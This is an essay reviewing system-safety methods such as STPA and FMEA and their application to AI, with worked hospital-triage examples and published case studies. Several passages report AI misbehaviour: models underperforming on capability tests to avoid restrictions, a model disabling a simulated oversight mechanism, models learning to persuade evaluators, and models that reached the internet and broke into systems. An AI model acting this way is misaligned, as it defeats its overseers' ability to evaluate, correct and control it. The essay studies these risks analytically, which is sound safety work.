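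Vaughan's research suggests that public documents are not enough. The commission's main volume had led her to believe that managers broke the rules, and she corrected this only by reading the hearing transcripts and NASA's procedures. She then used more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and the risk assessments for every shuttle launch to trace how NASA's idea of an acceptable risk had changed over almost a decade.

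A comparable study of an AI company would need at least the following:

- the limit that staff set before each safety test, the result, and any later change to the limit with the reason for it;
- every exception to the company's rules, with the names of those who approved it and those who knew about it;
- every safety objection by staff, including those that turned out to be mistaken, and what happened to it;
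- the same records for releases that caused no trouble, and for several companies.

Normalization of deviance predicts that companies will often relax a limit soon after a model exceeds it, and that managers will make exceptions more easily after each uneventful release. It also predicts that objections will lose detail before they reach the executives who decide. Records of uneventful releases would help researchers test whether companies with more of these signs later have more accidents.

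Researchers rarely get such access before a disaster. Vaughan could do her study because the commission had the power to demand documents and testimony, and later put them in a public archive. Part of the equivalent record for AI may not exist. Software tools automatically save every version of a program, but according to Kroll and colleagues, developers record their reasons for changing a requirement or goal only in scattered notes, if anywhere.

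## The system-safety critique of machine learning practice

A developer who wants to show that a model is safe usually trains it to refuse harmful requests, measures how often it still complies, and publishes the scores. Researchers who follow Leveson argue that this work cannot establish safety, however well the developer does it. Their argument is short:

1. Whether a loss happens depends on the model, the people who use it, the equipment it controls and the rules around it.
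2. Training changes only the model, and testing measures only the model.
3. Therefore, training and testing a model cannot by themselves show that a system is safe.

*Unsafe at any AUC* calls model properties such as robustness and alignment (behaving as developers intend) necessary for responsible design, but not enough to establish safety. The disagreement is over how much safety work remains once a model has these properties. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, who has developed the critique most fully, thinks a great deal remains.

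### Leveson's seven lessons

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, took seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* and applied them to AI.

| Leveson's lesson | What Dobbe recommends | His main example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system | Software that predicts crime |
| A chain of events cannot fully describe an accident | Limit how the system may behave, and decide who enforces each limit | A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 |
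| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Write down what the system must achieve, what it can observe and change, and how its surroundings work | The Dutch childcare benefits scandal |
| Operators' errors come from their working environment | Keep designers' and operators' understanding of the system in line | The fatal Uber crash in 2018 |
| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include software suppliers in the hazard analysis | Large language models |
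| Systems drift towards higher risk | Audit them, investigate accidents, and make it easy to report problems | Reporting systems in aviation and health care |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Agree in advance how to judge mistakes, and allow appeals | The Boeing 737 MAX |

Crime prediction shows how a hazard can lie outside the model. Suppose people in two neighbourhoods commit crimes at the same rate, but police patrol one twice as heavily and make twice as many arrests there. A model trained on the arrests sends even more patrols to that neighbourhood. Engineers can adjust the model's output to satisfy a statistical measure of fairness, but officers still decide whom to stop. Their arrests become training data for the next version, creating a feedback loop that a designer who analyses only the model will miss.

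In the benefits scandal, Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The country's data protection agency concluded in 2020 that they had used software to classify people by risk. Many families fell into debt, and some had to sell their homes. Dobbe analyses the case with Leveson's control loop. The software influenced decisions about families using illegitimate inputs, nobody had modelled how a false accusation would affect a family, and no safety goal ruled out false accusations.

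A more accurate classifier would have falsely accused fewer families, but those it misclassified would still have needed a way to contest the decision. Dobbe thinks an analysis that included the families' health and finances would have shown the need for this protection. That is plausible, but officials looking for fraud might not have thought to include health or finances.

Dobbe also warns that applying these methods to AI isn't straightforward, because AI's flexibility makes it hard to write down what the system should do. He sees a benefit in trying anyway, because a team that can't state the constraints that would keep an AI system safe has a reason not to use one.

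### A research agenda and four real failures

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper that Dobbe had cited by 2022, tested an influential research agenda against real cases. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and five colleagues published the agenda in 2016. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the deployed system produced harmful and unexpected results, and they sorted safety problems by where the technical design went wrong. Raji and Dobbe looked for a real case of each of three of these problems.

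Safe exploration means limiting the harm a system does while it learns. Self-driving car companies learn on public roads, where Uber used hired test drivers and Tesla collected data from its customers' cars. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, the company already had a way to supervise its drivers, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings of their behaviour.

In May 2016, a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a truck that was crossing a highway in Florida. The driver could take over at any time, which satisfied what researchers call safe interruptibility, but he did not brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla's method of checking for hands on the wheel did not keep drivers engaged.

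Raji and Dobbe overstate the board's finding on Uber when they say it declared the company's poor safety culture the official cause. Dobbe's 2022 account is more accurate. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak risk assessment, oversight and safety culture as contributing factors. The technology also mattered in the Tesla crash, where the system couldn't recognize a truck crossing its path. A system that could might have prevented the crash even with an inattentive driver.

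The agenda's next problem was negative side effects, which are harms that a designer did not anticipate. Raji and Dobbe's example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. Netflix released customers' records for the contest, and researchers showed how to identify people in them. Customers sued, and Netflix cancelled a further contest. The harm came from the decision to release the data, not from an algorithm, and it fell on people who had no say in that decision. Raji and Dobbe therefore think the word "unanticipated" hides a conflict of interest.

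Scalable oversight concerns objectives that are too vague or too expensive to check often, so developers substitute something easier. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an adviser for cancer doctors built on IBM's Watson. Because privacy law prevented the use of patient records, the system learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. Raji and Dobbe add that it could not adapt when regulators approved a new drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. The drug can't explain why the project ended, though, because they date its discovery to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the hospital's break with Watson. IBM's genomics product did better, in their view because genetic data are consistent and structured, which suits machine learning.

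These cases show that causes outside the model can matter a great deal, but not how often they do. Raji and Dobbe chose cases to fit three of the agenda's headings and left out other headings, including poor performance on inputs unlike the training data. That heading would suit the Tesla system's failure to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. Their conclusion that investigators hardly ever attribute such failures to a technological malfunction is too strong for the evidence.

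### Is safety being mistaken for reliability?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sponsored by governments after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, was a much larger effort than the 2016 agenda, with contributions from ninety-six experts. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and concludes that the best technical methods for reducing the risks still have highly significant limitations. In his reply, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) found this unsurprising because he thinks technical methods applied to a model cannot deliver safety at all.

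His main charge is that the 2025 edition treats safety as the reliability of a model's output. He cites its statement that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs, but this is weak evidence, because "reliably" there describes the methods. The glossary is better evidence. It defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs, but harm also depends on how people use the outputs. Pilots safely use weather forecasts that are often wrong, and an accurate face recognition system can help a government persecute a minority.

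Dobbe also objects to the definition of a system in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* as models combined with parts such as interfaces and filters. This definition left out users and organizations, and so also left out remedies such as training staff, changing procedures or banning a use. The report did separate models from systems, using the example of the ChatGPT app and the GPT-4 model inside it, and it covered risks from both.

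The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), moved part of the way towards Dobbe's position. He was one of its informal reviewers, but that doesn't show he caused the changes.

| Term or topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Avoiding harmful outputs, such as dangerous information or costly malfunctions | Being unlikely to cause harm, through either misuse or malfunction |
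| System | Models combined with parts such as interfaces or content filters | Models combined with parts such as a chat interface |
| System safety | Described in the part on managing risk, but absent from the executive summary | Listed among methods for analysing risk, with a glossary entry for STPA |

The new definition of safety concerns harm instead of outputs, and a separate entry defines reliability as performing an intended function consistently. The definition of a system still leaves people out, but Bengio and colleagues also define a "deployment environment" that includes the institutions around a system, and this environment is central to their analysis of how people might lose control of AI.

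### Foreseeable failures and unintended harm

The 2025 edition grouped false information, bias and loss of control as malfunctions that can cause harm even when users intend none. Dobbe asks whose intentions matter. A person who asks a chatbot for advice usually can't tell that an answer is wrong. The developer knows that some answers will be wrong, so it can foresee harm that users can't. He thinks that calling the harm unintended shifts responsibility from the company to the user, who becomes another moral crumple zone.

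A harm can be both unintended and foreseeable, because a developer can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing each case. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. Even at a rate of 1 percent, a service that answered 10,000 such questions a day would give about 100 potentially harmful answers daily. Its developer could not predict which ones, but could warn users, send certain questions to a doctor, or keep the model out of medicine.

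Dobbe's argument is weaker for kinds of failure that nobody has seen. Downer's epistemic accidents, in which well-tested beliefs turn out to be wrong, are unintended in the fuller sense. For these, a company's duty is to look for unknown failures and limit the harm they could cause. The 2026 edition still calls its subject "unintended reliability failures". It also notes that agents make it harder to decide who should pay for harm, especially when several agents interact.

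### The curse of flexibility

Leveson's "curse of flexibility" arises because software lacks the physical limits that discourage needless complexity in machines. An engineer who adds a function to a machine has to find space, power and strong enough materials for it, whereas a programmer can add one by typing. The limit on software is therefore how much people can understand, and they get no warning when they pass it.

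Dobbe quotes Leveson's judgement that nearly all serious software accidents of the previous two decades came from "requirements flaws, not coding errors". The Mars Polar Lander's software met its specification, but the specification was wrong. Each added function makes such flaws more likely. Ten functions that can each be switched on or off give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. When a problem appears, a company under pressure tends to patch the software rather than rethink the design, and the patch adds more complexity.

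Leveson writes that the worst case is when nobody understands what the software should do, or even what it should not do. Dobbe thinks large generative models are the clearest example yet. Nobody can tell from their billions of parameters what they will do, and their makers sell them before customers have chosen what to use them for. For example, code that breaks into a network is useful to an engineer testing her own company's defences and dangerous in the hands of a thief, but both may send the model the same request. A developer can't write a complete requirement for the model without knowing who is asking and why.

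Dobbe adds that many serious software problems come from outsourcing, which separates programmers from the people who know the setting. A company that builds a product on someone else's model has outsourced the product's most important part. The model's developer may not know that the model is used in a hospital, where the staff understand what a wrong dose does to a patient.

This explains well why general-purpose models are hard to specify, but customers can remove much of their flexibility. If a company uses a language model only to sort complaints into five categories, the rest of its software can receive only five results, and engineers can plan for each one being wrong. The model's other abilities then hardly matter. The curse of flexibility mainly affects products that pass the flexibility on, such as chat assistants and agents with many tools.

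### What "oxymoron" means

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. But his definition of safety implies that, without a context, it is as meaningless to call a model unsafe as to call it safe. He could consistently say that a model is neither, but that would not be an argument against building one.

The other conclusion is that general-purpose systems are more dangerous because they are used for more complex tasks that people understand less well. Dobbe asks whether they are fundamentally unsafe and answers, "In some ways, yes." This claim depends on the curse of flexibility and is a matter of degree, since a general model can be used for a narrow task. His practical advice is more moderate than his slogan. For many safety-critical uses, he suggests simpler models or other solutions that engineers can analyse. That advice would hold even if general-purpose AI were safe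 for low-stakes uses such as drafting letters.

### Hazards that begin inside the model

*Unsafe at any AUC* rejects questions about risk "from AI" because they distract from how parts interact in real systems. Dangerous capabilities test this position. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

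System safety can itself recommend changing the model. In Leveson's terms, a model's dangerous knowledge is not a hazard on its own, because the hazard would also have to include a malicious user who can reach the model and obtain materials. A toxic chemical in a sealed tank isn't a hazard on its own either, but Leveson and colleagues' first preference is still to replace it with something harmless. The equivalent for AI is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that developers can do this for at least some knowledge of biological threats by filtering the training data.

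This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall them or monitor their use, and users can remove their safeguards. Others can still restrict access to laboratory materials, but the developer's control is limited almost entirely to what it put into the model or left out.

Unintended goals are a harder case, and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a model can acquire them. In one experiment, human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The developers had rewarded the wrong thing, a flawed requirement of the kind Leveson describes.

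In the other experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The requirement was sound and the code had no faulty line, but the agent had learned behaviour that matched the requirement only in the situations it had already met. Leveson's division of faults into flawed requirements and coding errors leaves out this kind, and analysing the people and rules around the agent would not have corrected it.

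A model can also undermine the feedback that system safety depends on. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on a capability test when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Leveson's control loop can represent this as misleading feedback, like the valve light at Three Mile Island. But that light was wrong in a fixed way that an engineer could trace through the wiring. A model's results may be misleading only when its input resembles a test, so more testing of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

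Many of these experiments were contrived. One model that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism had been told to reach its goal "at all costs". Bengio and colleagues, who drew on evidence from before December 2025, found only basic versions of such behaviour in laboratories and thought current systems could not yet cause a loss of control. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are stronger evidence, because they happened on real systems. Both the test environment and the models' behaviour contributed to them. The environment was misconfigured and let the models reach the internet, where they broke into systems they found.

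The 2026 edition's analysis of loss of control includes both levels. It says loss of control would require three things: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the AI the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. A company can therefore reduce the danger by withholding permissions or by fixing the model, even if it can't do both.

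### One model in thousands of settings

Dobbe argues that safety requirements should be set for the whole system first and then passed down to its parts. A company that does this must check whether the model meets the requirements set for it, and often can't do so alone. If a model fails badly on 1 request in 100,000 and each of 1,000 companies tests it on 10,000 requests, each company has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing the failure. If the companies pooled their tests, or the developer ran 10 million of its own, the failure would appear about 100 times on average.

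Developers also know what data they used and what went wrong in training, and they often don't disclose it. Because a few models underpin products in health care, finance and education, Bengio and colleagues warn that one fault can spread through all of them. These are good reasons to assure a model in its own right, just as a maker of electrical cable tests it and states the load it can carry. An electrician needs that rating to wire a building safely, although the rating alone doesn't make the building safe.

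Such a rating is much harder to write for a model. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between test results and behaviour in use. In one study, language models adjusted to sound warmer made errors, including unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, yet scored about the same on standard tests. A company could have learned little about the adjusted model from a rating of the original. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses.

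*Unsafe at any AUC* distinguishes verification, which means checking that engineers built a system correctly, from validation, which means checking that they built the right system. A model's developer can do much of the verification, but validation requires knowledge of the particular hospital, bank or school using the model.

### How far safety cases answer the critique

Some AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases, which older industries already use. Bengio and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "in a given operational context". This definition includes Dobbe's main point, that safety depends on the context in which a system operates. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to safety cases, and researchers are working on safety cases meant to show that a model is unlikely to subvert its controls.

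In 2026, a developer's safety argument can draw on more than the model's training. For example, it can include isolation and monitoring, both of which Anthropic improved after its incidents. In Leveson's terms, isolation enforces a constraint and monitoring supplies feedback. An argument that combines them with training doesn't assume that the model will always behave well, so the criticism that it confuses a reliable model with safety doesn't apply.

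A safety case addresses the critique best when a company runs its own agents on its own computers, because the same organization chooses the permissions, watches the logs and can stop the work. It addresses much less of the critique when customers build the model into their own products, because the developer can't describe how a customer's staff will use the output or who will be harmed if it is wrong. A customer would have to write a second safety case for its own setting, using the developer's as evidence.

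The 2026 edition illustrates defence in depth with slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer covers the holes in the others. But as the Patriot shootdowns showed, a layer adds little protection if it fails whenever another does, and a monitor that runs on the same model may miss whatever the training missed. *Unsafe at any AUC* classes the Swiss cheese picture among older ideas that treat failures as random. A good safety case would have to show why no single cause, such as an agent that can access the monitor's settings, could defeat several layers.

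The case should also cover the organization. Monitoring is of little use if nobody reads the alerts, as with Uber's unwatched recordings, or if the person who reads them can't halt the work. A developer usually writes the case for its own release, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before a model comes out, whether the developer has accepted too much risk.

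## Applying systems-theoretic hazard analysis to AI

STPA, the hazard analysis method based on Leveson's STAMP model, is one way to identify the hazards that a safety case must address. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps: defining the losses and hazards, modeling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and working out scenarios that could lead to losses.

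An invented example shows how the steps work. Suppose a hospital's emergency department buys software to help decide who sees a doctor first. A nurse takes each new patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure and enters them with a description of the complaint. A model assigns each patient high, standard or low priority, and a screen lists the waiting patients by priority. The nurse can change any priority. A vendor built the model and updates it a few times a year.

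### Losses, hazards and controllers

The hospital starts with the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.

| Loss | Hazard |
|---|---|
| A patient dies or suffers lasting injury | A patient who needs urgent care waits longer than is safe |
| Some groups of patients get worse care than others | Equally ill patients wait for different times because of their age, sex or language |
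| Patients' private information gets out | People without permission can read the triage records |

A patient can wait too long and still recover, so the wait is a hazard and not a loss. A hazard also has to be something the hospital can control. "A patient has a heart attack" doesn't qualify, because the hospital can't prevent heart attacks that begin at home. Restating a hazard as a requirement gives a safety constraint, here that no patient who needs urgent care may wait longer than is safe. This constraint is too general to act on, so the remaining steps make it more specific.

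The next step is the control structure, which analysts usually draw as a diagram with the most powerful controller at the top.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Nurses, and the vendor through a contract | Sets staffing levels and rules for rechecking patients | Waiting times and incident reports |
| Vendor | Model | Trains and updates it | Accuracy figures and complaints from the hospital |
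| Nurse | Model and patient queue | Enters measurements, changes priorities, calls patients | The screen, and what the nurse sees and hears |
| Model | Patient queue | Assigns high, standard or low priority | The nurse's entries |

Each controller also has a process model, which Thomas (2024) describes as beliefs formed from feedback and other information. The triage software's information about a patient is only as recent as the nurse's last entry. The nurse has beliefs about both the patients and what the software is doing.

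### Four ways to make low priority unsafe

Analysts then take each control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. The table does this for "assign low priority".

| How the action becomes unsafe | Triage example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The model gives standard priority to a patient with a sprained ankle, who then sees a doctor before someone sicker |
| Given when unsafe | The model gives low priority to a patient with early signs of a stroke |
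| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The model gives low priority before the nurse has entered the blood pressure, and the nurse moves on to the next patient |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software raises everyone to standard priority after two hours, so patients who could safely wait delay sicker ones; or a patient gets worse while the low priority stays in place |

The description of an unsafe control action always includes the context, because the same action can be more dangerous in one situation than in another. Giving low priority to a stroke patient is much less dangerous in an empty department, where a doctor sees everyone within minutes. The full description names the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. For example, the model keeps a patient on low priority after the patient has got worse, so the patient waits too long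 for urgent care.

### A loss with no broken parts

The last step is to explain how an unsafe action could happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a procedure by Thomas that covers four places where a control loop can break down. The controller may make a bad decision from good information, as when the model underrates stomach pain in older patients. The information may be wrong or late, as when a blood pressure cuff reads too high. A good decision may never take effect, as when the screen freezes. Or the process may not respond, as when a nurse calls a patient who has gone outside.

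The most instructive scenarios are the ones where everything works as specified. Suppose the vendor designed the model to recalculate a patient's priority whenever a nurse enters new measurements, and the hospital's rules require nurses to take new measurements when a patient's priority rises or the patient asks for help.

1. At 7 p.m. a 70-year-old man arrives with stomach pain. His measurements are normal, and the model correctly assigns low priority on that information.
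2. He is bleeding internally. Over the next two hours his blood pressure falls, and he becomes too drowsy to ask for help.
3. The model doesn't recalculate his priority, because nobody has entered new measurements.
4. The nurse doesn't take new measurements, because his priority hasn't risen. The nurse believes the software is keeping watch over the queue.
5. At 10 p.m. he collapses.

Each rule is reasonable, but each depends on the other to start the process. Slides from INCOSE, an international society of systems engineers, label this kind of case "unsafe but not unreliable" and assign it to STPA rather than FMEA. An engineer using FMEA might list "nurse forgets to recheck a patient" as a failure, but in this case the nurse didn't forget anything. A thoughtful engineer could spot the gap without STPA, but STPA requires analysts to examine the feedback in every loop, so they are less likely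 to miss the gap.

Carlucci and colleagues write constraints in three forms, to prevent a hazardous state, to get out of one, and to recover if harm has followed. For the triage assistant, they could be:

- A nurse must take new measurements from every low-priority patient at least once an hour.
- If a patient's measurements are more than an hour old, the software must mark the priority as out of date and alert the nurse in charge.
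- If a patient comes to harm while overdue for a check, staff must treat the patient, recheck everyone else who is overdue, and find out why the first two constraints failed.

The constraints have drawbacks. If 40 low-priority patients are waiting and each check takes five minutes, hourly checks take 200 minutes of work every hour, more than three nurses can do. The hospital might check every two hours instead, or buy wristbands that measure pulse continuously. The new alert is also a control action, so analysts have to ask the same four questions about it. If it sounds too often, nurses may start to ignore it.

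### Extending the diagram back to training

The triage diagram includes the vendor but not the steps the vendor took to build the model. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, most often self-driving vehicles. Only two modelled development as well as operation, and none looked inside the trained model.

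DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA by Qi and colleagues, adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and for the layers of a neural network. They tried it on a car's automatic emergency brake, trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good ones. Ordinary STPA can identify that the brake might fail to send the right signal. With the added loops, they traced this to possible mistakes by developers, such as leaving a goal out of the reward or choosing a wrong hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training. Inside the network, they identified a filter too coarse to extract enough detail from its input.

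Ordinary STPA can find developers' mistakes if analysts include the developers in the diagram, although Qi and colleagues say that it cannot. An analyst of the triage assistant could, for example, add the vendor's data team and ask the four questions about the action "choose the training labels". The analyst might then notice that the labels record how long past patients waited, not how ill they were.

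The analysis of layers goes further beyond ordinary STPA but fits the method less well. A coarse filter is a design choice, not a command given at the wrong moment. It is dangerous only if it makes the brake miss an obstacle, which an analyst can't tell from a diagram. The remedies Qi and colleagues recommend are mostly standard training techniques. One is to reuse past experience during training, although their description of the training stage already includes a store of past experience for that purpose.

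DeepSTPA's developers compared it with an earlier team's STPA analysis of a braking system on six attributes. They rated DeepSTPA's coverage of hazards and causes as comprehensive and ordinary STPA's as partial, but rated DeepSTPA as slower and harder to use. The ratings were their own, and they acknowledge that a larger diagram naturally yields more findings. They did not test whether removing the extra causes DeepSTPA found would make a car brake more safely.

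### Different diagrams for different kinds of AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) kept the four steps and studied how analysts should interpret them for different kinds of AI. They worked with experts on three systems, drew nine control diagrams, and used what they learned to write guidelines called PHASE.

| System | Who or what is in control | How the analysis changes |
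|---|---|---|
| A linear model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, under development in the Netherlands | The physician, or the software if the hospital requires physicians to use it | Analysts draw a diagram for each arrangement |
| A reinforcement learning system that sets insulin doses, under development in Canada | The software, with no person approving each dose | Analysts treat the software as a controller that may change its behaviour as it learns |
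| Image generators that artists use for storyboards | Developers and artists, who have little direct control over how the model makes an image | Analysts concentrate on how developers build the system and how artists use and publish a particular image |

The sepsis case is directly relevant to the triage assistant. A nurse who can change a priority with one tap controls the model. With the same software, the model in effect controls the nurse if the hospital demands a written reason for every change and questions nurses who make many.

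PHASE also widens the range of losses beyond death and damage. For the storyboard system, these include loss of creativity and diversity, and harm to its users' time and reputation. The guidelines add a source of accidents that traditional STPA does not usually consider, which is that retraining, an update or a new use can change what the system can do while the safeguards stay the same. The triage vendor's next update could create this problem if the hospital kept rules written for the old version.

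What analysts find depends on where they draw the system's boundary. When Rismani and colleagues analysed the insulin system in use, they identified 17 unsafe control actions, all functional faults such as a wrong or late dose. Social causes appeared when they analysed the design stage, where developers might train the system on a narrow range of patients, so that it gives worse doses to everyone else.

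Rismani and colleagues' main example of what simpler methods miss is a misdiagnosis. An audit of the sepsis model's accuracy or fairness could produce acceptable results, yet a doctor who trusts the model too much or misreads its warning could still make the wrong decision. The argument is sound but hypothetical, since they did not run such an audit for comparison. They also did not show that STPA would find more than talking with the doctors for an afternoon.

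A separate study of image generators compared STPA with FMEA and concluded that STPA was more structured and took account of causes such as how a company organizes development. For the three case studies, the lead author did the analyses and checked the hazards against published work and with experts. Graduate students tried the guidelines, and their feedback improved the wording. These checks can catch obvious errors, but they don't measure how many hazards the analyses missed.

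### Loss of control as a hazard

Two recent papers use STPA to study how people might lose control of AI. The idea is already central to STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, examined the simplest case, in which people oversee a system that contains an AI. They listed factors in each part of the loop that could contribute:

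- **Rules.** Regulators may not keep up with the technology, or may relax a rule after a quiet period that was only luck.
- **Decisions.** An organization may depend on the AI too much to switch it off, or its staff may act too slowly.
- **Beliefs.** Overseers may misjudge what the AI can do or what it is pursuing, or may not notice that an update has changed it.
- **Feedback.** Reports about the AI's behaviour may be late, incomplete or misleading.

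Barrett and colleagues applied the list to a fictional intelligence agency that uses an AI to flag bomb threats in chat messages. The hazard is a planned attack that nobody has identified. One contributing factor is that overseers may miscalculate the error rate from the messages they sample and so leave a faulty system unchanged.

They found the list easy to use and many of its entries relevant, but this is weak evidence because they wrote both the list and the example. They did not compare the list with other methods, but they cite a 2025 study in which Simon Mylius applied STPA to an AI coding agent and found that it could identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

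One objection is that it makes little sense to draw control loops for an AI far more capable than the people overseeing it. Barrett and colleagues reply that chief executives already control organizations whose combined abilities exceed their own, though they accept that a superintelligent AI would be a different problem. They add that if analysts can't draw an effective control structure for a system, its designers have learned not to build it. This assumes analysts would recognize an ineffective structure, but a diagram based on wrong beliefs about the AI could give designers false confidence.

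Carlucci and colleagues studied a more concrete setting, in which an AI developer's engineers use a coding agent on the company's software. They based their description of a generic developer on public documents. They define loss of control in this setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, undo or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The table gives three of their eight hazards.

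| Hazard | Constraint | A contributing factor |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards don't match the model's abilities | Keep safeguards in step with the model, and restrict the model if they fall behind | The company installs a new model before adjusting its monitoring |
| The agent works faster than overseers can notice a problem and respond | Slow the agent down, or hold its output until oversight catches up | Alerts wait in a queue, or the company takes too long to approve a shutdown |
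| The agent's changes enter the company's software without an effective independent check | Require such a check before any change goes in | Reviewers read the agent's explanation first and then judge the code by it |

A correct decision can come too late to prevent harm, even when all the equipment works. If an alert takes 30 minutes to reach a person and the agent acts every ten seconds, the agent takes 180 more actions before the person sees the alert.

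Carlucci and colleagues also used STECA, a way of analysing early design documents, to look for gaps in companies' published safety policies and in regulations. They found a named role with authority to widen a model's use before a full audit, but none with authority to narrow it. They used a related method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to study how ordinary variation in people's work can add up. Over several months, for example, staff may grant a few exceptions to permission rules and switch off alerts that have never caught anything. Each change seems reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards at once. Unlike Vaughan's normalization of deviance, this drift can happen even if nobody has seen a warning sign.

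Carlucci and colleagues correctly argue that tests of the model would not reveal any of these problems, but this is unsurprising because such tests can't show who in the company may restrict the model's use. A comparison with an ordinary management audit would be fairer, but they did not attempt one. They also had no operational data to check whether the problems occur in practice. Their analysis is somewhat more credible because they dropped one pattern as unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed and another as ordinary software quality management.

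### Missing hazards, disputed losses and no probabilities

*STPA Primer*, an early guide to the method, claims that analysts using STPA identify more causes than those using traditional techniques. They may still miss some, however. Qi and colleagues, citing the handbook, describe the four types of unsafe control action as complete, but analysts can apply them only to actions that appear in their diagram. Rismani and colleagues, for example, left nurses and parents out of one sepsis diagram to keep it simple, although a parent may be the first to notice that a baby looks ill.

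*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal structure for writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check them for gaps. This should help reviewers notice a missing scenario, but it will help less if the analyst left a person or machine out of the analysis. Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis method that guarantees a complete list.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different diagrams and find different hazards, and say the method makes such judgements easier to audit but does not remove them. Rismani and colleagues list "clinician misdiagnoses the patient" as a hazard, but their diagram includes diagnosis among the physician's control actions, so another analyst could reasonably have called the misdiagnosis an unsafe action rather than a hazardous state.

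Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists. If they work separately, the overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many scenarios they all missed. Suppose Ana finds 20 scenarios for the triage assistant and Ben finds 24, with 12 on both lists. Ben found 12 of Ana's 20, or 60 percent. If his 24 are also about 60 percent of all scenarios, the total is about 40. Together they have found 32, so about eight are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because analysts with similar training tend to overlook the same things. None of the four studies reports a measure of agreement between analysts.

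People can also disagree about what counts as a loss. Everyone regards a plane crash as one, but Rismani and colleagues note that there is no such consensus about many harms from AI. Suppose the triage assistant moves older patients up the queue because they get worse faster, and younger patients wait for hours in pain as a result. Whether this is a problem depends on whether the hospital counts pain as a loss, and STPA can't settle that. If the hospital writes down its list of losses, others can at least see what it left out.

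Carlucci and colleagues define losses from the developer's point of view. Their list includes the company's reputation and revenue, but they treat deaths among the public as losses to society, a higher-level stakeholder. They chose this boundary to keep the analysis manageable. A regulator using the same method would need a different list and might reach different conclusions about which safeguards matter.

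STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so the hospital can't use it to judge whether three extra nurses for hourly checks would save more lives than a second doctor at night. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards, because estimates based only on public documents would look more precise than they are. They leave the ranking to developers, who have incident records and know how much work their reviewers can handle.

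A hospital could collect some of the missing data before relying on its triage software. The Dutch sepsis system has run in "shadow mode", producing predictions that doctors do not use in their diagnoses. If the hospital ran its triage software this way, it could count how often a patient got worse while the software kept the priority low. The hospital could not learn how much nurses would come to depend on the software, because nurses who don't use it will keep checking the waiting room themselves.

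## What practitioners found when they tried safety engineering on machine learning products

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s, tries to supply the estimates of likelihood that STPA leaves out. An analyst lists everything that a product or process must do and the ways each step could fail. For each failure, the analyst notes the effect, the cause and any existing check that might catch it, and then gives three ratings from 1 to 10:

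- Severity is how bad the effect would be.
- Occurrence is how likely the cause is to arise.
- Detection is how likely the existing checks are to miss the failure, so 10 is the worst rating.

Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team works on the failures with the highest numbers first. The table shows two invented failures of the triage assistant.

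| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives low priority to a patient with appendicitis | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| The waiting list stops updating for a few minutes | 4 | 6 | 7 | 168 |

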